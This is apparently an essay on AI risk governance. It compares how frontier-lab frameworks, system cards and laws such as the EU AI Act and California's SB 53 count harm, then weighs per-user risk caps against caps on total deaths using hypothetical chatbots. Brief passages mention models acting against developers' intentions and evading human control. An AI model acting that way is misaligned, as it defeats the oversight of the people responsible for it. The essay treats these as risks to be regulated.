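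The policy uses numbers for some capabilities. For example, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost. The policy has no such number for how many people a model may harm. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the danger that remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic (2026) says these reports quantify risk across all its deployed models, but the policy sets no maximum for the result.

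The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the language of population risk. Several of its Critical Capability Levels describe a model that would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines probability with severity, and "additional" limits it to the risk the model adds. The framework gives no figure for a severe scale, so an outsider can't calculate whether a model reaches one of these levels.

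OpenAI and Anthropic also take their rivals into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic used to promise to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It must now explain the comparison when it justifies a release partly by the risks other developers pose. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the Risk Report.

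This kind of argument can let every developer leave a large harm out of its accounts. Suppose two chatbots each cause 50 deaths a year, and if either were withdrawn, its users would switch to the other and face the same risk. Each developer could truthfully claim that withdrawing its own chatbot would save nobody, although the two together cause 100 deaths a year.

### What system cards decide

Developers apply their frameworks to particular models in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new releases. They usually give their verdict on severe risks as a capability level or a phrase. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treated three new models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and concluded that their safeguards sufficiently minimized the associated risks.

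Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, and without step-by-step human direction, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards, so reaching the framework's highest level doesn't by itself stop a release. In November, the company determined that GPT-6.2 Astra was also High in self-improvement, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

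Anthropic states its overall assessment in words rather than numbers. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it judges the model partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk (the danger from a model acting against its developers' intentions) it had rated "very low". In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating for catastrophic harm of this kind to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers can't tell whether this increase was from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

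System cards contain many more numbers about everyday harms, but most are scores on deliberately hard prompts and don't measure how often users get a bad reply. OpenAI gives this warning about GPT-6 Astra's scores for users under 18. The card reports that Astra did better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories, including self-harm and emotional reliance.

Comparing a model with an earlier one is useful for detecting regressions, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a level of harm is acceptable. A rule that each model must be no worse than the last would allow whatever rate of harm the first model had. It would also allow the number of cases to grow with the number of users.

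### What the laws count

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks were a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Unsurprisingly, these laws also rely on capabilities and severe events.

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It doesn't specify whether this means the probability for one user or for all users together, so lawyers for a developer and for victims could both cite the definition. For Model A, a popular chatbot, one user's chance of harm over a year is 1 in 10 million, but the chance of at least one case among all users is practically 100%.

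The Act uses user numbers as one way to decide which models pose "systemic risk" and therefore carry extra duties. The main test is the computing power used in training. The law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its number of registered end users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. These numbers determine which developers must assess their risks, but do not limit how much harm the models may cause.

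Developers of such models must report serious incidents without undue delay. A single death or serious harm to one person's health qualifies if the model led to it directly or indirectly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, sets the deadline for a first report at 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. Developers report each case separately, so the reports give the number of incidents but not the rate at which they occur.

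The code also requires developers to decide in advance which systemic risks they will accept. They must define measurable tiers based on capabilities and may add risk estimates, either as a probability distribution or as a word such as "moderate". METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on the code to write a template that companies can adapt. The template has a section on how a company determines whether a risk is acceptable, which the company could complete without stating how many deaths it would tolerate.

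California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by the size of a single event, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess these risks, but they choose their own thresholds.

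SB 53 sets a lower threshold for reporting harm from certain causes. If a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers bodily injury, the developer must tell the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither duty would apply if a user died after following a chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine, because the developer had not lost control of the model.

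New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered harm to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the act close to California's law, but developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, is the only one of these laws written mainly to address harm that a chatbot may do to its own users. It applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs. From July 2027, their operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts.

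The number of referrals will be difficult to interpret because the law doesn't require operators to report how many users they have. Suppose one operator with 10 million users makes 10,000 referrals and another with 100,000 users makes 500. The larger operator makes 20 times as many referrals, but its rate per user is one fifth of the other's. Even if the rate were known, a high one could mean that many users are in distress or that the chatbot detects distress well. An operator that missed every suicidal user would report zero referrals. One person can also receive several referrals, so the count can exceed the number of people referred.

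The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, imposes its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess their systemic risks every year, reduce them and pay for independent audits. X is large enough to have these duties, but Vergnolle found that its annual risk reports did not assess Grok.

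| Instrument | Unit | Whose harm | Does a number trigger action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability level; thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Anyone | No numerical limit on risk; reaching a level requires safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Capability tier; deaths or losses in one incident | Anyone | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion defines the risks it includes |
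| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability threshold; chance of a catastrophe | Society as a whole | No number for harm |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Capability level; added expected harm | Society as a whole | No number for harm |
| EU AI Act, classification of models | Computing power, users | Anyone | 10^25 operations, with user numbers as further grounds |
| EU AI Act, incident reports | Individual incidents | Anyone | One death or serious injury requires a report |
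| SB 53 | Victims or damage in one incident | Anyone | More than 50 people or $1 billion defines catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | Severe incidents | Anyone | Reports are due within 72 hours |
| SB 243 | Crisis referrals per year | Users | No |
| Digital Services Act | Monthly users in the EU | Users and the public | 45 million users bring extra duties |

### Proposals for numerical limits

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung made an early case for numerical limits on risk in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A capability threshold sets what a model may be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards, while a risk threshold limits the risk directly. In their example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Such a threshold would limit the added chance of an event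 of a certain size, so it is closer to the frequency-number criteria for industrial accidents than to a limit on risk per user.

They did not want companies to base release decisions mainly on such numbers yet. They recommended setting a risk threshold first, using it to choose capability thresholds, and then relying mostly on those. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. If it thinks five groups might attempt such an attack each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 50,000. The company must then work out which test results would indicate that much help.

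The number of groups and the meaning of the test results are largely guesswork. With 50 groups instead of five, the allowed increase for each would be 1 in 500,000. Koessler and colleagues considered the difficulty of estimating risk the main drawback of risk thresholds. They thought that regulators should ultimately set the thresholds, and that thresholds should arguably guide decisions more directly if risk estimates became reliable.

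Since then, the idea has influenced the structure of companies' policies more than the numbers in them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a month before the paper appeared, leading AI companies had promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define it in terms of capabilities. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues for an integrated framework adapted from nuclear power and aviation. Ziosi and colleagues describe standard risk management as a process in which an organization first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then estimates the risk and compares the two. They find that emerging practices for frontier AI often depart from established methods and may even undermine them.

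The usual objection to binding limits is that nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe accurately enough to apply them. If the plausible range for a model runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 a year, a limit of 1 in 1,000 doesn't determine whether it can be released. A company under commercial pressure could choose assumptions that bring the estimate below the limit, and readers might not see how much of a precise-looking figure was guesswork. A wrong limit could also be harder to correct in a law than in a company's policy.

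Capability thresholds avoid only part of this problem. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out confidently that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Deciding that a capability is dangerous enough to require safeguards also takes at least a rough view of the risk. Stating that view as a number would let other people challenge the assumptions behind it, even if the number were not binding.

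The objection is weaker for harms that happen often enough to count. If investigators could identify the cases that Model A caused, they would expect to find about 100 a year, and chance would usually move the total by no more than 20. Finding those cases and establishing what caused them would still be hard, but the regulator would be correcting an imperfect count instead of guessing the frequency of an event that has never happened.

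### Models A and B under each rule

To see how these rules treat ordinary harms, suppose that the harm in Models A and B is a fatal overdose after wrong advice about a medicine. Model A has a billion users and 100 deaths a year, and Model B has 100,000 users and one death a year. The table applies the rules as if both models were covered, and includes the two hypothetical limits modeled on the FAA's:

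| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability level for weapons or cyberattacks | Unaffected by the overdoses | Unaffected by the overdoses |
| More than 50 victims in one incident | Never reaches it, because the deaths are separate | Never reaches it |
| Report every death | About 100 reports a year | About one report a year |
| Extra duties at 45 million EU users | Applies if at least 4.5% of its users are in the EU | Can't apply |
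| Invented limit of 10 deaths a year | Exceeds it tenfold | Passes |
| Invented limit of 1 in 1 million per user per year | Passes | Exceeds it tenfold |

The capability and single-incident rules don't catch either model. They may still be sensible for preventing the disasters they target, but a developer that satisfied them would have shown nothing about overdoses.

A limit of ten deaths a year would tend to affect the larger provider first. Model A would typically reach its tenth death in early February. Model B, with one expected death a year, has about a 1 in 9 million chance of reaching ten, so in practice it would never reach the limit, although each of its users faces 100 times the risk. If B became popular, it would exceed the limit at about 1 million users, whereas a model with A's risk could grow to 100 million.

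A threshold based on user numbers takes even longer to apply to a dangerous model. A service with just under 45 million users would not have the extra duties, whether it caused four or five deaths a year, at Model A's level of risk, or nearly 450, at Model B's.

A limit on deaths from each source also lets small harms add up, as it does with hazardous waste sites. If 1,000 developers each released a model like B, the models would have 100 million users in total, a tenth as many as A, but would cause about 1,000 deaths a year, ten times as many as A.

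A limit on the rate would apply to B whatever its size, but a regulator would struggle to enforce it using incident reports. If B had one death in its first year, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly risk per user would run from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. That range includes the limit of 1 in a million, so the regulator could not be sure B had exceeded it.

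## Which unit should decide whether a model is acceptable

A limit on each user's yearly risk would stop Model B, whose 100,000 users each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of a fatal overdose. A limit on total yearly deaths would stop Model A, which causes about 100 deaths a year among its billion users, a risk of 1 in 10 million each. People disagree about whether small risks to many people add up to one serious objection, so better data alone would not settle which limit is right.

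### The case for individual risk

The best-known argument for looking at one person at a time comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an action is right if it follows from a principle nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) describes a natural way to apply this test. We find the strongest complaint that any one person has against each option, without adding different people's complaints together, and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

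In Scanlon's example, a worker named Jones is receiving extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Most people think we should rescue Jones even if millions are watching, but someone who adds up the viewers' annoyance must accept that, with a large enough audience, the total would outweigh Jones's pain.

To apply the theory to risk, we need to know how strong a complaint against a risk is. "Ex ante" contractualists judge an action by people's prospects beforehand, so they multiply the strength of a complaint against a harm by the probability of that harm. On this view, individual risk is the right unit, because a complaint against a 1 in 10 million risk of death has one ten-millionth of the strength of a complaint against certain death, whether the model has one user or a billion.

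Johann Frick defends this view with an example that Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out and then criticizes. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors choose one of three vaccines, which have these effects:

| Vaccine | Effect on the million children |
|---|---|
| Paralyzing | Saves everyone, but permanently paralyzes one of each child's legs |
| Unreliable | Gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
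| Selective | Saves 999,000 children unharmed, but cannot save 1,000 whose names the doctors know |

Frick compares the paralyzing and unreliable vaccines for a single child, Ann. If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the paralyzing vaccine gives Ann 8 and the unreliable one gives an average of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the unreliable vaccine, and the same holds for every other child. Frick concludes that the doctors should use it, although they expect 1,000 children to die with it and none with the paralyzing vaccine. Afterwards, the doctors could tell every family that they had done what was best for that family's child. If they used the selective vaccine, they could not say this to the families of the 1,000 named children, so Frick ranks that vaccine last.

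By the same reasoning, a developer may release Model A if its benefit to each user outweighs a yearly 1 in 10 million risk of death. Steuwer compares a risk of 1 in 40 million to crossing the road or cooking with gas, and Model A's risk is only four times that.

However, this argument doesn't support a fixed limit on individual risk. The unreliable vaccine carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death and is still the best option for every child. The relevant test is whether each person's benefit outweighs that person's risk. A fixed limit needs a further reason, such as that users can't judge the risk for themselves. *“First, do no harm”?*, a paper on medical screening, argues that we should care about how policies affect each person's prospects in absolute terms. That concern might justify a limit on the risk that any policy may impose on a person.

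John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, applies ex ante contractualism to Geoffrey Rose's cases, in which saving the most people conflicts with helping those at the highest risk. John argues that the theory fits our intuitions in many of these cases, but that it may be impossible to make it fit all of them. The difficulty arises with the earlier chatbot with widespread risk, where the 1% of users at high risk accounted for 1,000 added cases a year and everyone else for 1,980. If the developer could protect only one of the two groups, an ex ante contractualist would choose the high-risk users, because each of them has a complaint 50 times as strong as any other user's, even though this would lead to 980 more cases a year than protecting everyone else.

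### The case for population risk

Model A's deaths are highly predictable, and each victim will be identifiable afterwards. A regulator who considered only individual risk, and could remove the harm from just one of the two models, would choose B, saving one person a year instead of 100.

In *Against 'Individual Risk'*, Adler (2005) argues that regulators should base their decisions on population risk, or another measure that accounts for how many people are exposed, rather than on the risk to one particular person, whether that person's exposure is high or low. Adler finds that agencies such as the EPA and FDA widely use rules based on individual risk, so the argument challenges common practice.

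The people who will die of an overdose next year are real and have families, and a developer who can't name them still knows roughly how many there will be. Yet it is easy to care less about victims whom nobody can identify in advance. Heinzerling (2000), in *The Rights of Statistical People*, observes that the "statistical person" of regulatory economics is no one's sister, daughter or mother, and in one conception is only a collection of risks.

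### Prospects against outcomes

Some contractualists agree that different people's complaints shouldn't be added together, but judge an action by its outcome. These "ex post" contractualists ask what the worst-off person could complain of after the event, and they give that complaint full weight even if that person was unlikely to be the victim. They would choose the paralyzing vaccine, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg.

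Hidden victims are a serious problem for judging by prospects. In a thought experiment by Michael Otsuka, which Steuwer discusses, a government can stop a deadly pathogen in one of two ways. It can release a hazard over Florida, which will cost a man named Bob Johnson his leg, or release dust over California, which will kill exactly one of 40 million people, someone with a genetic predisposition that nobody can identify in advance. Each named Californian has a 1 in 40 million risk and so only a trivial complaint, so judging by prospects suggests that the government should spare Bob's leg. Otsuka and Steuwer both reject this because one Californian is certain to die from the dust, and not knowing who it is doesn't make the danger to that person smaller.

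Rüger makes a similar objection with 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot the person in the one weak box, who will die, or shoot at the 25 strong boxes, whose occupants will survive with disfiguring injuries that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we should save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so an ex ante contractualist would let the person in the weak box die. Rüger doesn't see why making the boxes opaque should change whom we save.

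Frick could reply that, behind opaque glass, all 26 hostages would prefer the villain to shoot at the weak box. That is a good reply when nobody can find out who the victim will be. Frick argues that when finding out is possible but very expensive, acting on the average risk is still justifiable to everyone, because there are reasonable limits to what we must spend on gathering information.

The reply is less convincing for a chatbot, because developers can often learn more with modest effort. If all of Model A's risk fell on the 1% of users who were already unwell, each of them would face a 1 in 100,000 risk. A developer who avoided looking for this group could keep telling everyone that their risk was 1 in 10 million. Judging by prospects should therefore include a duty to look for high-risk groups, at least where a developer already runs classifiers that detect signs of distress.

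Steuwer's solution is to use the objective chance that a person faces, not what anyone knows about it. The Californian with the predisposition faces certain death, so that person's complaint gets no discount. But if a roulette wheel picked the victim at random, nobody's fate would be fixed beforehand, everyone would have a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, and Steuwer would allow the government to put California at risk. A chatbot user who is already close to a psychotic episode resembles the Californian with the predisposition. A user who gets a wrong dose because the model's replies are partly random is more like the victim of the wheel.

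Judging by outcomes would forbid too much. At least one of Model A's billion users will almost certainly die because of it, and that person's complaint is far stronger than any other user's about losing a useful chatbot. An ex post contractualist would therefore have to ban Model A, and presumably cars and many medicines too. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualist principles either aggregate after all or would rule out ordinary risky activities. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the same dilemma and recommends the ex ante version. According to Rüger, Scanlon originally judged by outcomes but has since changed his position, crediting Frick.

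Judging by outcomes also differs from judging by population risk, which is easy to miss because both seem to be about actual deaths. In another of Otsuka's cases, each of the 40 million Californians has an independent 1 in 40 million chance of being shot by a gun in the sky. The expected number of deaths is one, as it is for Model B in a year. There is a 63% chance of at least one death, a 26% chance of at least two and an 8% chance of at least three. Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should discount the worst-off person's complaint to 63% of a complaint against certain death, the second worst-off person's to 26%, and so on. The sum of these probabilities equals the expected number of deaths:

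0.632 + 0.264 + 0.080 + 0.019 + … = 1

But contractualists look only at the largest complaint, which is 63% for Model B and almost 100% for Model A. By that measure, A is only about 1.6 times as bad as B, although it kills 100 times as many people. To get a ratio of 100, we would have to add up different people's complaints, which contractualists reject.

Suikkanen proposes a middle position that counts both the harms that actually occur and the risks that people have to live under. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also can't explain why society owes compensation to people harmed by a risk that was acceptable beforehand. A developer might justify Model A to every user in advance and still owe something to the families of the 100 who die.

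### Adding up trivial risks

Radiation experts have a separate objection to adding up tiny risks. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice is the basis for most national radiation rules, uses a quantity called collective dose, the sum of the doses everyone in a group receives. Multiplying it by the risk per unit of dose gives an expected number of cases. But *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) warns against calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses in large populations.

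To see what worries ICRP, suppose a billion people each receive one microsievert, about what a person gets from natural sources in four hours. The collective dose is 1,000 sieverts. At ICRP's estimate of about 5% harm per sievert, that comes to 50 serious cases, or a risk of 1 in 20 million per person. No study could detect a risk that small. The calculation assumes that harm is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses. If tiny doses are in fact harmless, the true number of cases would be zero.

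This objection is statistical rather than moral. ICRP still wants regulators to keep the number of people exposed as low as reasonably achievable, which would make little sense if small risks to many people didn't matter. The newer guidance *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021) calls collective dose a valuable tool for choosing between protective measures, such as when an employer weighs large doses to a few workers against small doses to many. But it says that case counts calculated from extremely low doses in very large populations are "more misleading than informative".

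Whether this objection applies to an AI model depends on how the risk was estimated. If investigators identified 100 fatal overdoses that Model A caused and divided by a billion users, the individual risk would be tiny, but the total would be a count of actual deaths. The count could still be wrong, but it would not rely on extrapolation to tiny exposures.

The objection does apply when an analyst extrapolates from heavy users to light ones. Suppose talking to a chatbot for 20 hours a week adds 1 in 10,000 to a person's yearly risk of psychosis. If the added risk is proportional to time, it is 1 in 1.2 million for people who use the chatbot for 10 minutes a week, and 900 million of them would have 750 extra cases a year, but they would have none if brief use is harmless. An analyst with no data on light users should report the heavy users' cases separately and not treat the 750 as a finding.

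The moral objection to adding up harms across people is strongest when the harms are trivial, like the television viewers' annoyance in Scanlon's example. If a chatbot wastes a minute of each of a billion people's time, nobody suffers more than a wasted minute. But if it gives each of them a 1 in 10 million risk of death, about 100 of them die. Scanlon's example doesn't justify dismissing those deaths. An ex ante contractualist would reply that each user's complaint is still trivial, so the disagreement about whether to judge prospects or outcomes remains.

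### Whether the number of users matters for release

A company might defend Model A by pointing out that the benefits grow with the number of users just as the deaths do. If each user gets a yearly benefit b and bears an expected harm h, measured in dollars, then for N users:

net benefit = N × (b − h)

The result is positive whenever b is larger than h, whatever the value of N. At the earlier value of $10 million per death, the harm comes to $1 a year for each of A's users and $100 for each of B's. If both models give each user a benefit worth $50 a year, the totals are:

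| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per year | $50 billion | $5 million |
| Harm per year | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Net benefit per year | $49 billion | −$5 million |

Under these assumptions, a regulator should allow Model A and stop Model B, although A kills 100 times as many people. If B's benefit were worth $150 per user, the regulator should allow both. We therefore can't use the number of deaths to decide whether to release a model unless we also know what people gain from it.

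The benefit has to be the gain over the best alternative. If another chatbot were equally useful and caused half as many deaths, Model A would add risk but no benefit, and the case for keeping it on the market would be much weaker.

### What a safeguard is worth

The number of cases matters much more when a developer decides whether to pay for a safeguard. The standard measure is the cost per case averted:

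cost per case averted = cost of the safeguard ÷ (N × p × share of cases prevented)

Here p is the individual risk. Take a safeguard that halves the risk and costs $10 million a year regardless of the number of users, such as a team that maintains a filter for dangerous medical advice. Another safeguard also halves the risk but costs $0.50 a year per user, perhaps because it uses extra computing power for each reply. For each model, the results are:

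| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted per year by either safeguard | 50 | 0.5 |
| Cost per death averted, fixed-cost safeguard | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Cost per death averted, per-user safeguard | $10 million | $100,000 |

If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the fixed-cost safeguard is worth far more than it costs for Model A but only half of what it costs for Model B. B would need 200,000 users for the safeguard to break even. This difference is the best argument for demanding more of popular models. A developer with a billion users can prevent many deaths at a low cost per death, so it has little excuse not to.

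By contrast, the number of users, N, does not affect whether the per-user safeguard is worth its cost, because the total cost and the total reduction in risk both grow in proportion to N. Dividing one by the other leaves the cost per user divided by the reduction in each user's risk. Whether a safeguard is worth paying for therefore depends on population risk if its cost is fixed, and on individual risk if its cost is per user. Most real safeguards have both kinds of cost.

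If regulators relied on cost per death alone, B's users could remain in much greater danger simply because there are few of them. An ex ante contractualist would object that each of them has a complaint 100 times as strong as that of a user of A. A's developer could help them by sharing its filter. If adapting it for Model B cost $1 million a year, the cost per death averted would fall from $20 million to $2 million.

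A developer can compare safeguards without putting a price on a life, by spending a given safety budget where it prevents the most deaths, but it does need a price to decide how large the budget should be. Some people object to setting such a price at all. Heinzerling argues that economists talk about statistical lives partly to avoid the fact that most of us could not put a price on our own sisters or friends.

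### Where the scale argument fails

The argument that the number of users doesn't matter assumes that the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. In the earlier fraud example, 200 of a model's billion users cheated 2,000 pensioners a year. If each victim lost $100,000, the losses would total $200 million, far less than the $50 billion benefit to users. But each of the pension scheme's 400,000 members would have an expected loss of $500 a year, and those who didn't use the model would get nothing in return. The users' benefit doesn't justify the model to these pensioners. The developer could compensate the victims in full by charging each user $0.20 a year, although stopping the scammers would be better.

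Harm to third parties may not grow in proportion to use. If none of a model's new users are scammers, the benefit can double without adding any victims.

An unequal distribution of risk among users creates a similar problem. In the earlier example of concentrated risk, a million of a chatbot's billion users had an added risk of 1 in 500. If each case is a death, the chatbot would cause about 2,100 deaths a year, a harm valued at $21 billion. A benefit of $50 per user would still leave a net gain of $29 billion, but each high-risk user would bear an expected harm of $20,000 a year for that $50 benefit. A developer who can identify these users can't justify exposing them by pointing to the average.

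The calculation also treats 100 separate deaths a year like a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of 100,000 deaths at once. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than save a few from certain harm of the same kind. A faulty update that made 50,000 people ill in the same week could overwhelm hospitals, and patients who would normally survive might die. The harm per user would then be higher for a model with many users than for one with few.

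More gradual harms can also grow faster than use. Suppose the harm per user rises by $0.10 for every million users, perhaps because people who used to correct each other's mistakes now all rely on the same answers. If n is the number of users in millions, the net benefit in millions of dollars is n × (50 − 0.10n). At 100 million users, it is $4 billion. At 500 million it falls to zero, and at a billion the model does $50 billion more harm than good. Benefits can also grow faster than use, for example if more users help a developer discover rare faults sooner. It is unclear which effect is larger for chatbots, so a developer should not assume that a model with a good record among a million users will be equally safe with a billion.

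### Three rules for Models A and B

We can now compare three possible rules. One is a cap per person, here a yearly risk of 1 in a million. Another is a cap on cases, here ten deaths a year. A combined rule could follow ICRP's three principles for radiation, which require a source to do more good than harm, exposure to be as low as reasonably achievable, and no individual's total dose to exceed a limit. For an AI model, it might have three conditions:

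1. The model's expected benefits must exceed its expected harms.
2. No user, and no group that the developer can identify, may have an average yearly risk above 1 in a million.
3. The developer must adopt any safeguard that costs less than $10 million per death averted.

The table applies the three rules to both models and to two variations of Model A, assuming that the benefits exceed the harms:

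| | Cap per person | Cap on cases | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 100 deaths | Passes | Fails | Passes if it adopts the fixed-cost safeguard |
| Model B, 1 death | Fails | Passes | Fails until its risk falls tenfold |
| Model A with ten times the risk, 1,000 deaths | Just passes | Fails | Passes only if it adopts both safeguards |
| Model A with all its risk on an identifiable 1% of users | Passes on average, fails for that 1% | Fails | Fails until that group's risk falls tenfold |

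The cap per person gives A's developer no reason to make A safer. The developer could let the risk rise tenfold, causing another 900 deaths a year, and still comply.

The cap on cases would force A's developer to cut the risk tenfold or lose 900 million users. If those users moved to chatbots with B's level of risk, about 9,000 of them would die each year. A rule meant to reduce deaths could therefore greatly increase them.

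The combined rule would let Model A stay on the market but require the fixed-cost safeguard, which would cut its deaths from 100 a year to 50. The cost condition would not require that safeguard for Model B, where it costs $20 million per death averted, so B's users are protected by the cap per person instead.

The cap might need exceptions. ICRP does not apply its dose limits to patients, because they receive radiation for their direct benefit. If Model B helped people manage a life-threatening illness, a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 might be worth taking, as the unreliable vaccine was. A regulator could raise the cap when users understand the risk and clearly gain from the product, but should not extend the exception to risks that fall on other people.

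The combined rule also requires more information than either cap alone. The regulator has to estimate benefits, the cost of safeguards and the number of deaths they prevent. A developer that wanted to avoid a safeguard could exaggerate its cost. The rule will work best for harms that investigators can count and safeguards that several developers have already tried.

### Splitting one product into many

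Each rule is easy to evade if a developer can decide what counts as one product. Suppose A's developer divides its billion users among 100 apps that run on the same model. With one expected death a year, each app would pass the cap on cases. The developer could also avoid the combined rule's condition on cost. For a single app, the $10 million filter would prevent half a death a year, at $20 million per death prevented. But one filter would work for all 100 apps, so the real cost is still $200,000 per death prevented.

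The cap per person would miss both this split and one that divides a model's uses instead of its users. If B's developer replaced it with ten apps, for medicines, diet, sleep and so on, and the same 100,000 people used all ten, each app might carry a risk of only 1 in a million to each user. Every app would meet the limit, but each user's total risk would still be 1 in 100,000.

ICRP warns against "artificially subdividing a source" to avoid protective action, and against combining sources excessively to exaggerate the need for it. To prevent both, it links the definition of a source to the choice of protective measures. An AI regulator could likewise group all the products that a single safeguard would cover, across versions, countries and subscription plans. For a medical-advice filter, the group would include every app that runs on the same model, but not the company's unrelated image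 generator.

To stop developers from splitting up uses, the regulator would have to apply the per-person cap to each user's total risk, as ICRP does with radiation dose. That is feasible when one company runs all the apps, but much harder when people use chatbots from several companies, because no developer can see how much its users rely on the others.
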